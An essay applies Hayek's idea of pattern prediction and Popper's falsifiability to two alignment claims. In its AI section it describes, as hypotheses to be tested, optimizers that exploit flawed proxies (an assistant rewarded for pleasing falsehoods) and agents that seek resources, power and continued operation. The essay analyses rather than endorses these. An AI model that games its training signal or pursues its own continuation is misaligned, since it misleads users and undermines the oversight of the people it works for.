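# Hayek's pattern predictions and the claims of AI alignment theory

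## Hayek's account of pattern prediction

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist and political philosopher who shared the 1974 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. Much of his work concerned prices. Price signals economize on information, in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, so multitudes of people can cooperate without sharing a language or knowing that the others exist. From the early 1950s Hayek also worked on what a science of markets can predict, given that no observer can collect all the facts on which a market's outcome depends. He answered that it can predict the kind of outcome that will appear, but not its particulars. He called this a pattern prediction, and he held that it was scientific because it could turn out false.

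Similar claims appear in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers often argue about systems that nobody has built yet, and they mostly forecast kinds of behavior rather than particular acts or dates. Hayek never discussed these claims, so applying his account to them goes beyond what he proposed. With his account, we can ask which outcomes each claim rules out and under what conditions.

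Hayek developed the account over two decades. He began in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) by complaining that writers on scientific method had taken nearly all their examples from classical physics. He argued that other sciences may proceed differently because the situation in their fields differs, which does not imply that they are less advanced. He carried the argument further in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*. According to the foreword of the German translation, *Die Theorie komplexer Phänomene* (1972), he wrote it in 1961, published it in 1964 in a volume in honor of the philosopher of science Karl Popper, and added to it for a 1967 reprint. The best-known version of the account is his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974).

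### A theory as a class of patterns

Hayek starts from the fact that an algebraic equation with letters in place of numbers describes a whole family of cases. For example (the illustration is not Hayek's), someone who knows only that a is greater than zero in y = ax² + bx + c still knows that the curve has exactly one lowest point, rises on both sides of it, and has a left half that mirrors its right. Finding a curve with two low points would show that the equation is wrong. Setting a = 1, b = −4 and c = 7 gives a single curve, whose lowest point is at x = 2, y = 3.

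For Hayek, a theory likewise defines a class of patterns, and the particular facts that fill in its blanks, which he calls data, pick out one member of the class. Physicists can usually find the data, so they use the general formula as a tool for making specific predictions. In other fields nobody can fill in the blanks, and perhaps nobody ever will. The theory then remains "algebraic". *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, by the philosopher Scott Scheall (2015), quotes Hayek's remark that such a theory "ceases then to be a mere tool and becomes the final result" of the theorist's efforts. Hayek called the corresponding kind of account an explanation of the principle, which shows how a kind of outcome comes about but leaves any one instance partly unexplained. He regarded explanation and prediction as two aspects of the same thing, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

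Hayek's standard example from economics is the system of simultaneous equations that Léon Walras introduced in the nineteenth century to relate the prices and quantities of all goods. Anyone who had all the data could calculate every price, but Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of the theory, thought it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could find all of it. Hayek traces this view back to sixteenth-century Spanish schoolmen, who held that only God knows the mathematical price. The equations are still useful because they show how the parts of a market depend on one another, and under what general conditions demand will come to match supply.

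In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Hayek gives the more domestic example of telling someone that the rug in his study has a pattern of diamonds and meanders. The listener doesn't learn the colors, the size of the figures or how they fit together, but he can easily tell whether Hayek was right when he sees the rug. A plain rug would prove Hayek wrong. Physical science has such cases too. A mineralogist who says that the crystals of a certain mineral are hexagonal doesn't specify their size or position, but a cubic crystal would still prove him wrong. In Hayek's view, though, physicists generally expect to be able to add the missing details when they want them.

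Both examples are easier cases for Hayek's account than the ones he cared about, because the visitor knows which room to enter and the mineralogist knows which mineral is on the bench. A pattern prediction about a market holds only under certain conditions, such as competition among a fairly large number of people. An observer who sees the pattern fail has to establish that those conditions held before concluding that the theory is wrong.

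In his Nobel lecture, Hayek gave the example of a ball game between a few people of about equal skill. With enough facts about each player at each moment, down to attention, heart, lungs and muscles, an observer could probably predict who would win. Nobody can get those facts, so science cannot predict the result, however well the observer understands how each fact would affect it. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognize which one the players have started and know which kinds of actions to expect and which not to. In soccer, for instance, the spectator can predict that outfield players will not run upfield with the ball in their hands, even when nobody could predict the winner.

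Hayek set a very low bar for what counts as a prediction. People readily call it a prediction that the moon will be full at a stated second tomorrow, but they hesitate to call it one that the moon will not be full tomorrow. In a passage of *Degrees of Explanation* that DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, reprints on the blog Cafe Hayek, he calls this only a difference of degree. A traveler may care more about hearing that there is no water along the route than about most positive forecasts. Even a statement that excludes a single conceivable event is a prediction, since that event may occur. Popper measured a theory's content by the outcomes it forbids, and by that measure such a statement has some content, though very little. A claim can therefore count as a prediction in Hayek's sense and still be of no use to anyone.

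### Why the particulars stay out of reach

Hayek attributed the shortage of data to complexity, which he proposed to measure by the smallest number of elements an instance of a pattern needs to show all the typical features of its class. An orbit needs only two bodies, while a competitive market needs a fairly large number of traders. The measure applies to the pattern, regardless of the object's size. A liter of gas contains an immense number of molecules, but pressure, volume and temperature are enough to describe much of its behavior, so in that respect the gas counts as simple.

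Averages can predict how a gas behaves because it makes no difference which molecule is where. They fail where the outcome depends on how the elements are connected. Hayek took this distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. Where the connections matter, Hayek argues, a specific forecast requires full information about each element. No one could collect that information for market prices, because every trader's private knowledge has some effect on them.

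Fiori (2009) shows in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge* that Hayek's line between simple and complex subjects moved over time. In the 1940s he separated the natural sciences from the social sciences. In 1955 he described physics as the study of phenomena with few enough connected variables to treat them as a closed system, and he classed the theory of evolution with the complex subjects because it explains only kinds of phenomena. By 1964 he had dropped the idea of closed systems, because he thought the universe contains none, and distinguished subjects by their number of variables. On this view, complexity increases by degrees from inanimate matter through living things to societies, and physics is the name for whatever relatively simple formulas can describe.

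Fiori thinks that Hayek put too much weight on the number of variables. Hayek always described complexity as depending on both the number of elements and how they connect, but as late as 1982 he wrote that the number of variables in the explanatory theory measures the degree of complexity. Fiori objects that very simple structures can have a great many variables, and that counting them does little to explain how a whole comes to have properties that its parts lack, because those properties come from the connections. The objection is sound, and systems with few variables can also be hard to predict. When three bodies attract each other by gravity, for many starting positions tiny errors of measurement grow until nobody can forecast where the bodies will be. Hayek's count is at best a rough guide to where detailed prediction will fail. His underlying point, that a theorist can know the form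 of a process and lack the facts to compute its result, does not depend on the count.

### The doubt about laws

In the 1967 postscript Hayek went further and doubted whether sciences of complex phenomena have laws at all, in the usual sense of a fixed relation between a cause and an effect. He argued that this notion is clear for problems with two or perhaps three variables. In a system with many variables, one can hold all but two constant and call the relation between those two a law, but this law is valid only for those values of the other variables and changes whenever one of them does. Suppose that a 10% rise in the price of coffee cuts sales by 5%. That figure depends on the price of tea, on incomes and on what people like to drink at breakfast, and a change in any of these gives a new "law". Only the whole set of equations holds generally, and an infinite number of such particular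 laws follow from it.

For Scheall, this means that the cause of an order is the entire network of variables together with their values, not any single variable. According to Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*, Hayek questioned the whole model of science as exact prediction through laws, at least for complex phenomena. He still accepted theories but doubted one-line generalizations in which more of one thing brings more of another. In a complex field, such a generalization is incomplete until its author states what else must stay the same.

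### Missing data and missing theory

In his Nobel lecture, Hayek attributed the difficulty of prediction almost entirely to finding the facts. He argued that formulating theories was not the main trouble, and that once someone had the data, a computer could easily derive a prediction. Scheall calls this the data problem, in which the theorist has a theory but cannot find all the facts it needs. He argues that Hayek's own views also imply a theory problem, in which the theory leaves out relevant variables or connections. Complete data for the variables the theory does include would not solve this problem.

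Hayek never stated the theory problem explicitly, but Scheall finds it implied in his writing. In a 1956 essay on specialization, Hayek wrote that hardly any social event falls within the competence of a single discipline. In the early 1930s he complained that John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Money* had no theory of capital. Keynes conceded that a perfected theory would need one but replied that his own was adequate for its purpose.

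Scheall puts both problems on one scale, which he calls predictive degree. A prediction of degree 1 excludes every possible event but one, and a statement of degree 0 excludes none. A complete theory with p variables and no data lies in between, and this is Hayek's pattern prediction in its pure form. Each added fact moves it toward 1. If the theory loses a variable, the remaining p − 1 describe only part of the pattern, and each further loss removes another part. Scheall calls the results partial pattern predictions. Below some minimum number of variables, the theory excludes nothing.

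The scale cannot rank every case, because nobody can decide in the abstract whether a full theory without data rules out more than a meager theory with all its data. Some variables also matter more than others, so a theory with fewer of them can rule out more. For example, economics alone would presumably explain an economic event better than all the other disciplines together could without it. The theorist must also know how the variables connect, and how far their values or connections can shift before the order changes into a different one or breaks down. Scheall concedes that his account of predictive degree suffers from both problems, and so is only an explanation of the principle.

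Hayek mostly treats an omitted variable as a loss of detail, but an omission can also make the predicted pattern wrong. Suppose the true relation behind the earlier curve is y = 0.001x³ + x² − 4x + 7, and the theorist has left out the small cubic term. Between x = −20 and x = 20 the two curves are hard to tell apart, and rough measurements there would seem to confirm a curve that rises forever on both sides of one lowest point. But to the left of about x = −669, the true curve turns over and falls without limit. Knowing a, b and c exactly would not help, because the error is in the form of the equation. A theorist with only the data problem can still make a vague but true prediction, while one with the theory problem may predict a pattern that fails outside the range in which anyone has checked it.

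### The AI terms and the two claims

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A network has a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train the network by gradient descent instead of writing its behavior by hand. They choose a score for how bad the outputs are, compute which small change to each weight would lower that score, shift all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeat this many times. In some kinds of training, the score comes from a reward, a number assigned to the network's behavior, and the adjustments make highly rewarded behavior more frequent.

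An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that searches the web, writes code and runs it to complete a task. Designers can rarely measure directly what they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a company that wants a truthful assistant may reward it for high user ratings, but users sometimes rate a pleasing falsehood above an unwelcome fact. A system is aligned to the extent that what it pursues matches what people intend.

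Hayek's questions apply to two claims from alignment theory. One is that strong optimizers exploit proxies. The harder a process optimizes a measurable stand-in for a purpose, the more it tends to find results that score well but miss the purpose. The other is that agents seek resources. Whatever an agent's final goal, meaning what it wants for its own sake, it will also tend to want means such as resources and continued operation, because these help with nearly any goal. Neither claim specifies which flaw in which proxy a system will find, or which resource an agent will try to get, so both resemble the forecast about the rug. Unlike that forecast, they use the word "tend", which makes a single counterexample easy to dismiss. They also leave more of their conditions unspecified: how strong the optimizer must be, how far the proxy departs from the purpose, and what choices the agent has.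 In addition, the claim about proxies has the form "more of one thing brings more of another", which Hayek distrusted in complex fields.

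## How much a pattern prediction rules out

Hayek's claim that a pattern prediction can be false depends on Popper's idea that a theory's empirical content is measured by the outcomes it forbids. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper 1959, first published in German in 1934) pictures all conceivable events as the radii of a circle. An empirical theory must rule out some sector of the circle, because otherwise no observation could contradict it. A theory that rules out a wider sector has more empirical content and gives observers more chances to prove it wrong.

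On this measure, a claim gains content as it becomes less likely to be true. "It will rain somewhere on Earth tomorrow" is almost certain because it excludes almost nothing. "It will rain in Vienna between three and four tomorrow afternoon" excludes far more and will probably turn out false. Popper thought science should aim for claims that exclude as much as possible, and then try hard to refute them. In his view, a theory that survives severe tests has "proved its mettle" for the time being, but the tests don't show that it is true or even probable.

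Popper illustrated this with orbits. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the hypothesis that all planets move in circles rules out everything that the ellipse hypothesis rules out, and more. Extending either hypothesis from planets to all heavenly bodies also adds content. Popper also counted the observations needed to contradict a claim. Refuting the hypothesis that an orbit is a circle takes at least four observed positions, because a circle passes through any three points that don't lie on a line. Refuting the ellipse hypothesis takes at least six. The number rises with the number of quantities that the hypothesis leaves open.

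This count shows why a theory with many blanks worries a follower of Popper. A system of equations with hundreds of unknown values may be able to fit hundreds of observations, whatever they are. Popper cites the physicist Philipp Frank's remark that very general principles, such as the conservation of energy, tend to become tautologies, true whatever happens, unless a few measurements can fix the starting conditions.

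A theory can rule out more by restricting its unknown quantities without specifying their values. If a, b and c in y = ax² + bx + c can be any numbers, the curve can fit any three points with different values of x, so refuting the equation takes at least four points. If the theory also requires a to be greater than zero, three points can be enough. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) fit only a curve with a = −1, so they refute the theory even though nobody has measured a, b or c. Hayek's pattern predictions likewise get their content from restrictions on quantities that nobody can measure.

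### Hayek's reply to Popper

In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Hayek answered Popper by conceding that a theory of a complex field has small empirical content in Popper's sense, but insisted that it can still be false. He wrote that scientists should make their theories as falsifiable as they can, but should also move into fields where falsifiability falls as they advance. He considered this loss of falsifiability unavoidable in studying complex phenomena.

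*Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the essay, presents this as a "hard choice" between insight into complex phenomena and a narrow but common reading of Popper. On that reading, a theory is either falsifiable, and therefore science, or it is not. But the chapter on testability in Popper's own book treats falsifiability as a matter of degree. By his criterion, a theory that rules out only a small share of possible events still belongs to empirical science. Hayek and Popper agree up to this point.

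Popper and Hayek disagree about what a scientist should do when a theory has low content. Popper's rule is to prefer the theory that allows the most severe tests, provided it has passed the tests so far. If every exact theory of prices has failed and a vague one has survived, Popper would keep the vague one, as Hayek would, but he would treat its vagueness as a reason to go on looking for a bolder theory. Hayek thought that in some fields this search would probably never succeed, and that a scientist who kept demanding precision would end up with false precision. In his Nobel lecture he said that he preferred true but imperfect knowledge to a pretense of exact knowledge that is likely to be false.

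The disagreement therefore depends on whether the missing precision is permanently unattainable, and the history of weather forecasting offers evidence for both sides. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson published an attempt to calculate the weather by hand from physical equations, and his result was badly wrong. Computers, satellites and better methods later made forecasts several days ahead routine, so anyone who declared detailed forecasting hopeless in 1922 would have given up too early. Yet day-by-day forecasts still fail beyond about two weeks, because small errors in the starting data grow. Hayek's argument justifies imprecision only where there is some reason to think precision is unattainable, but a theorist can easily invoke it without giving that reason.

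### What a rise in demand forbids

Some pattern predictions rule out more than others. Suppose a newspaper reports that apples prevent colds, so people want more apples at every price, while supply (the quantity growers would offer at each price) does not change. Economic theory predicts that the price and the quantity sold will both rise.

A small model shows why. Before the report, buyers want 100 − 2P tons a day at a price of P, and growers offer 10 + P tons. The two amounts are equal at a price of 30, where growers sell 40 tons. The report adds 30 tons to what buyers want at each price, so they now want 130 − 2P. The price rises to 40 and sales rise to 50 tons. For any demand A − bP and supply C + dP with b and d positive, the price settles at (A − C)/(b + d) and the quantity at (dA + bC)/(b + d), so a rise in A increases both. An economist can therefore predict the two directions without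 knowing how large b and d are.

If price and quantity both change, they can move in four combinations: both up, both down, price up with quantity down, and price down with quantity up. The prediction allows only one of these. Suppose that the theory is worthless and each combination is equally likely. One market would then match the prediction by luck a quarter of the time, and ten independent markets would all match it with a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A prediction that contains no numbers can therefore pass a very severe test.

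Supply may shift as well. If a bad harvest cuts what growers offer at each price by 30 tons, they offer P − 20. With the higher demand, the price rises to 50 and sales fall to 30 tons. If a very good harvest instead adds 60 tons, the price falls to 20 and sales rise to 90 tons. When demand has risen and supply may have moved by any amount in either direction, the theory rules out only one of the four combinations, a fall in both price and quantity. The price can fall only if supply has grown by more than demand, and then the quantity must rise. Ten markets would now all fit the theory by chance about one time in eighteen, and it would take about 48 markets to bring the odds back to one in a million.

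Partial knowledge of the conditions recovers some of the loss. An economist who knows that supply grew, but not by how much, can predict that the quantity will rise but not whether the price will. This rules out two of the four combinations of price and quantity changes, and such a prediction would hold in ten markets out of ten by luck about once in a thousand times. If nobody knows whether demand rose, the theory rules out nothing. Its equations are the same in all these cases, and only the economist's knowledge of the conditions differs.

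The figure of one in a million also depends on two assumptions that often fail. In a growing economy with inflation, prices and quantities both rise in many markets for reasons unrelated to a newspaper report. If both would have risen anyway in 70% of markets, ten successes would occur by luck about one time in 35. Ten markets in the same booming town also share a cause, so they are closer to one test than to ten.

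### Claims that nobody can rank

Going from three forbidden combinations to one is a clear loss of content, because the one that remains was among the original three. Other pairs of predictions can't be ranked this way, because each forbids something the other allows. Suppose one forecast for the apple market is that price and quantity will both rise, and another is that the price will rise by exactly 5%. If the price rises by 5% and the quantity falls, only the first is wrong. If the price rises by 8% and the quantity also rises, only the second is wrong. Popper called one statement more falsifiable than another only if it forbids everything the other forbids and more. If neither forbids everything the other does, he called them non-comparable.

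Scheall's scale of predictive degree cannot rank a full theory without data against a partial theory with all its data. The two apple forecasts are a small example of this problem, since the forecast of two rises gives the whole pattern without its details, while the forecast of 5% gives every detail of one part. Scheall argues that ranking the two theories would take a further theory of how theoretical and factual knowledge combine to exclude events, which philosophical analysis alone cannot supply.

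Popper had a more basic reason to doubt that any single scale could rank all claims. He mentions the statements that all adult men are more than two feet tall and that all adult men are less than nine feet tall. Measured in feet, the second statement seems to rule out more, because it excludes every height from nine feet up, without limit, while the first excludes only heights up to two feet. But one can also describe height by how many men, laid end to end, would fill a mile. On that scale, the first statement excludes every number from 2,640 up, while the second excludes only numbers up to about 587. The ranking reverses, although the meaning of the statements has not changed. Popper concluded that any numerical measure of content for all statements must be partly arbitrary.

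Popper also used 0 and 1, but they mean different things on his scale than on Scheall's. He gives 0 to tautologies and other statements that no observation could contradict, and 1 to self-contradictions, which forbid every possible event. Every empirical theory falls between them. A claim that leaves exactly one event open scores 1 on Scheall's scale, while on Popper's it gets the highest score a consistent theory could have. On either scale, the numbers in between mean little by themselves. It is usually more useful to compare two versions of the same claim and see whether a qualification allows outcomes that the earlier version forbade.

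### Blaming an assumption

Suppose the newspaper report appears, and the price of apples rises while the quantity sold falls. The economist does not have to give up the theory, because supply may have fallen, the sales records may be wrong, or nobody may have believed the newspaper. The prediction followed from the theory together with several auxiliary assumptions, so its failure shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951.

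Even the standard example of a refutation has this loophole. Europeans who believed that all swans are white seemed to be proved wrong when they found black swans in Australia. Scheall jokes that they could have kept the belief by supposing that the Australian climate inverts the colors bird-watchers see.

In the chapter on method, reprinted in the anthology excerpt *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper admits that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". A defender can always call the experiment unreliable, or say that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding advances. Popper writes that defenders of Newton used both arguments against Einstein and that similar arguments are common in the social sciences. Since logic cannot rule out such arguments, he proposed rules of conduct for scientists. The highest of these is that the other rules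 of science must not protect any statement against falsification.

The rule allows some rescues. Popper approved of an auxiliary hypothesis that makes the theory easier to test, and he gave the example of Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. It made the older quantum theory much more precise. Two rescues of Newton's theory were also respectable when Urbain Le Verrier proposed them, because each gave observers a place to look. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from the theory. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams blamed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, later named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and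 in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained the oddity without it.

In the apple market, "supply fell" is a respectable way to rescue a failed prediction if someone checks the harvest. If the only evidence that supply fell is the failed prediction itself, the economist has in effect replaced a theory that rules out three combinations with one that rules out a single combination, after seeing the result.

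Scheall holds that only a prediction of degree 1 can be conclusively refuted, because it leaves no room for rescuing hypotheses. That seems too strong, since an astronomer who predicts the time of a full moon to the second and gets it wrong can still suspect the clock. Scheall's more modest conclusion is safer, that a theory with any positive predictive degree forbids at least one event, and observing that event counts against the theory. He also notes that missing data and missing variables affect every science to some extent, so the Duhem-Quine problem doesn't distinguish complex fields from simple ones.

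Failed predictions are harder to interpret in complex fields. A prediction there usually needs more auxiliary assumptions, and nobody can collect the facts needed to check them. The same lack of data that limits a prediction's detail also makes it hard to tell whether its conditions held, and so whether its failure refutes anything.

### Claims about what tends to happen

Most alignment claims are about what tends to happen or is likely to happen, and Popper regarded statements of this kind as a serious difficulty for his account. Consider the hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, the same as the ten lucky apple markets, but the hypothesis does not exclude them. It even implies that such runs will occur now and then if the tossing goes on long enough. No finite series of tosses contradicts the hypothesis, so Popper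 concluded that, in strict logic, statements of probability forbid nothing observable. Physicists nevertheless use them with great success and reject some as practically refuted.

To show why further rules are needed, Popper imagined someone who explains gravity as an accident. This person says that all particles really move at random, but that if the universe lasts long enough there will be a period when they happen to move as if gravity were real, and that we live in that period. The story is worthless because it can explain any regularity at all. Popper therefore added another rule of method, never to explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. The rule allows very improbable events and forbids only deviations that experimenters can predict and reproduce. For example, all the gas in a small container might withdraw into one half of it for a moment, but a physicist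 who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never tell whether it had been a mistake of observation.

Popper did not fix how improbable a result must be before scientists should treat it as ruled out, because with enough observations the choice matters little. Suppose one scientist rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair when the deviation from half heads has a chance of less than one in a thousand, and another waits for one in a million. With a hundred tosses, their thresholds are deviations of about 16 and 24 percentage points. With a million tosses, the thresholds are about 0.16 and 0.24 points, and the two scientists would disagree about hardly any real coins. Such disagreements are much more likely in an experiment with only a few dozen trials.

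Whether a tendency claim can be refuted depends as much on its wording as on the number of trials. "After every tail, a head will come sooner or later" is irrefutable, since the head can always come later than the last toss anyone has watched. "After every tail, the next toss is a head" is false and easy to refute. Popper traced the difference to the missing time limit in the first claim. A claim that sufficiently capable AI systems will eventually seek power is also irrefutable unless its author says how capable a system has to be and by when the behavior should appear.

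The claim about the coin contains a number, but "agents tend to seek resources" gives no rate that even a million trials could show to be wrong. The author could state a rate for a given kind of agent and task, though usually no one knows it. Or the author could predict a direction, for example that agents will collect resources more often in tasks where the resources help them reach their goal than in otherwise identical tasks where they do not. That is a pattern prediction like the one about apples. If experimenters ran many such pairs of tasks and repeatedly found no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction, Popper's rule would count the claim as refuted, even though some agents had collected resources.

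### Four questions for a pattern prediction

Someone who wants to know how much a claim of this kind rules out can ask four things about it.

1. When should the pattern appear? The prediction about apples applies when demand has risen and supply has not. Someone has to be able to check this without looking at the price and quantity, since otherwise the failures will simply count as cases where the conditions did not hold.

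2. What does the claim forbid? The answer should describe an outcome that an observer could recognize. For a tendency, it should be a result over many trials, with a limit on how long to wait.

3. What could excuse a failure? Every prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions, so some excuse will always be available. It matters whether the author named the assumptions beforehand, and whether anyone can test them separately, as astronomers could search the sky for Neptune.

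4. Do rival theories predict the same? Rising prices and quantities support the theory of demand very little if general growth would have produced them anyway. Popper advised testers to pick predictions that do not follow from the current theory, and above all those that contradict it.

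## Natural selection, Hayek's main example

Hayek thought that Darwin's theory of natural selection was probably the best example of a valuable theory whose details nobody can ever fill in. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* he described its basic mechanism. Organisms make copies of themselves, the copies differ in ways they can pass on, and the variants with a better chance of survival become more common. Over a long time this produces a great variety of structures adapted to their environment and to each other. Even a small advantage is enough for a variant to spread. If one in a thousand bacteria in a large population carries a variant that gives it 1% more offspring, that variant will make up half the population after about 700 generations.

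Hayek separated this mechanism from the history of life on Earth. He regarded claims about which species descended from which as applications of Darwin's theory to particular events, though people often take them to be the theory itself. In his view, if humans and apes turned out to have very different ancestors and to have come to resemble each other, as some marsupial and placental carnivores did, this would refute one application but not the theory. Even a biologist who knew exactly how likely each mutation (a change in the hereditary material) was, and what advantage it would give in each environment, could not explain why existing species have the structures they have, because nobody can recover the circumstances of the past two billion years.

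This separation leaves the theory with less content. If living species share ancestors, for example, there should be no fossil rabbits in rocks older than the first fish, but under Hayek's division that prediction is part of the history, not the theory. Alignment researchers who use evolution as an analogy for AI training also borrow only the mechanism, so it matters how much the mechanism rules out by itself.

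### Winged foals and pawless puppies

Hayek wrote that the theory would be refuted if, for example, horses suddenly began to give birth to young with wings, or if cutting off a hind paw in successive generations of dogs led to puppies being born without it.

Darwin would not have treated the puppies as a refutation. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he discussed dung beetles that often lose their front feet, and sacred beetles that never have any. He saw too little evidence that animals inherit mutilations, and preferred to attribute the missing feet to long disuse in the beetles' ancestors. On that explanation too, a parent's way of life can change its offspring. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard had reported that guinea pigs inherited an epilepsy he had caused by injuring their parents' spinal cords. According to the edition comparisons on Darwin Online,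 Darwin cited this report from 1861 as a reason for caution about ruling out inherited mutilations, and by 1872 he called the evidence for them "not decisive". In the preface to the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), he complained that critics ignored the "great weight" he had always given to the inherited effects of use and disuse.

Later work on heredity gave biologists their reason to rule out puppies that inherit an injury. The biologist August Weismann argued that the cells that become eggs and sperm are separate from the rest of the body, so an injury to the body leaves the hereditary material unchanged. From 1887 he cut the tails off mice and bred from them. He reported that five generations of tailless parents had produced 901 young, all with normal tails. A believer in inherited injuries could still say that five generations were too few. That objection has the same flaw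 as Popper's coin claim without a time limit, and it gets weaker with every further generation.

If the puppies were born without the paw, biologists would have to give up Weismann's account of heredity, but natural selection would continue. Animals would have another source of variation, and three-legged dogs would presumably leave fewer offspring. An observer would also need to check how the dogs were bred. In 1953 the British biologist Conrad Waddington reported that heating fruit-fly pupae made some of the flies grow wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies, and after about fourteen generations some of their descendants lacked the veins without any heating. By choosing the flies that responded to heat, he had gathered gene variants that made the response more likely, until it appeared without heat. The flies had not inherited an effect of the heat itself. If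 a breeder amputated a paw from every dog and bred from all of them alike, this kind of selection could not occur.

Biologists rule out winged foals using a different auxiliary theory, their understanding of mutation and development. The mechanism as Hayek states it sets no limit on the size of a variation. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries argued in the early 1900s that new species arise in single jumps, while still holding that selection weeds out the failures. Some mutations do have large effects, such as one that makes fruit flies grow legs in place of antennae. That mutation switches on a developmental process that the fly already has, but in the wrong place. A horse has no such process for wings, which would need bones, muscles and nerves in a working arrangement.

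Hayek could answer that his "theory of evolution" included what biologists knew about heredity, though he admitted that the theory was incomplete because so little was known about mutation. On this reading the combined theory rules out both events, but almost entirely because of genetics and the study of development.

### Popper's charge and his retraction

Popper also set aside the history of life, which he considered testable, and asked only about the mechanism. In his 1974 intellectual autobiography, he concluded that Darwinism was a "metaphysical research programme" and not a testable scientific theory. *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) explains that the phrase was less dismissive than it sounds. For Popper, such a program tells scientists which problems matter and what an acceptable solution would look like. He thought Darwinism did this well, and better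 than any alternative.

Popper's main example was life on Mars. If explorers found three species of bacteria there, a Darwinian would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive. The same answer would do for one species, or for none. Popper concluded that the theory does not really predict variety. At best it predicts variety under favorable conditions, and he thought it hardly possible to describe those conditions in general terms except as the ones in which variety appears. The theory did predict that change would be gradual, but so did several of its rivals. He also called the theory "almost tautological", because if the only evidence that a species is well adapted is that it has survived, its adaptation cannot explain its survival.

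Popper said Darwinism explains the gradual formation of species only "in principle", which is very close to Hayek's term "explanation of the principle". Popper considered such an explanation much weaker than physics demands, but Hayek thought biologists could not expect anything more.

In 1978 Popper said he had changed his mind about the theory's testability and was glad of the chance "to make a recantation". *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) reprints the passage. He now said that the theory can be formulated so that it is "far from tautological", according to the extract published by NCSE, an American organization that defends the teaching of evolution. But he thought the testable formulation was false. If every trait evolves because it helps its bearer survive, the peacock's tail should not exist. Darwin had explained such ornaments by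 sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates.

Popper's retraction therefore conceded little. Elgin and Sober (2017), in *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory*, argue that he did not change his mind about the substance of his claim. Dolbeault also thinks that Popper mostly changed the definition. A narrow Darwinism without sexual selection was testable and refuted, but biologists use a broader version that includes it, which remained hard to test.

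The philosopher Michael Ruse had already replied to the Mars example in 1977, saying that if a planet had separate habitats, genetic variation and a long history of life, but no new species had ever formed, biologists would have to doubt part of their theory. Dolbeault objects that Ruse put no numbers on these conditions or on the expected number of species, so a defender of the theory could always say that the habitats were too similar or the time too short. He adds that many rival theories also predict that organisms will adapt.

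Both objections are fair for Mars, but they are weaker in a laboratory, where an experimenter can create the conditions and compare two cases. In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano reported growing the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in tubes of broth. In tubes left standing, where the surface, the liquid and the bottom offered different conditions, new types repeatedly evolved within days, including one that formed a mat at the surface. This variety did not appear in tubes that they kept shaking, where conditions were the same everywhere. An experimenter can describe a standing tube without mentioning the variety that evolves in it, so this case avoids Popper's circle. The prediction is that more variety will evolve in standing tubes than in shaken ones, and the opposite result would have counted against it.

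Experimenters can also test some of the rival explanations. Popper thought that success with cases such as bacteria becoming resistant to penicillin did not exclude non-Darwinian explanations, for example that contact with a threat makes a few cells change in the way they need. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published a test of this idea, in which they grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each one to a virus that kills them. If exposure caused resistance, similar cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. If resistance had arisen earlier by chance, a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant descendants, and most others would contain few or none. In one set of twenty cultures, eleven had no survivors and one had 107, which is strong evidence against the virus having caused the resistance. Like Weismann's experiment with mice, though, this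 one tests where variation comes from, and selection would have acted on resistance from either source.

### Structures for another species' good

Darwin proposed a test that depends on selection itself. He wrote in the *Origin* that proof that any part of one species "had been formed for the exclusive good of another species" would "annihilate" his theory. A variant spreads because its carriers leave more offspring than others of their own species, so a part that only helped a different species would have no way to spread. Naturalists who thought that a creator had arranged species for the benefit of each other or of humans had no reason to expect such parts to be absent.

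Darwin looked for counterexamples and took the aphids that give ants a sweet liquid as one of the strongest. He kept ants away from about a dozen aphids for several hours, then stroked the aphids with a hair, as ants do with their antennae, but none gave up any liquid. When he let an ant reach them, they did so at once. The aphids seemed to be serving the ants. Darwin reasoned that because the liquid is very sticky, the aphids probably benefit from having it removed. This was only a guess at the time, but others could test whether aphids do better with ants. Ecologists who later kept ants away from aphid colonies often found that predators killed more of the aphids.

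Galls are a harder case. Some wasps lay eggs in oak trees, and the oak then grows a swelling that shelters and feeds the wasp's larvae. The swelling is oak tissue but seems to do nothing for the oak. Biologists explain it as the result of selection on the wasps, which cause the growth. This changes Darwin's claim, since a structure can now serve another species if that species causes it. The revised claim can still be tested. If the wasp controls the growth, different wasp species should cause differently shaped galls on the same oak, and their galls do have very different shapes.

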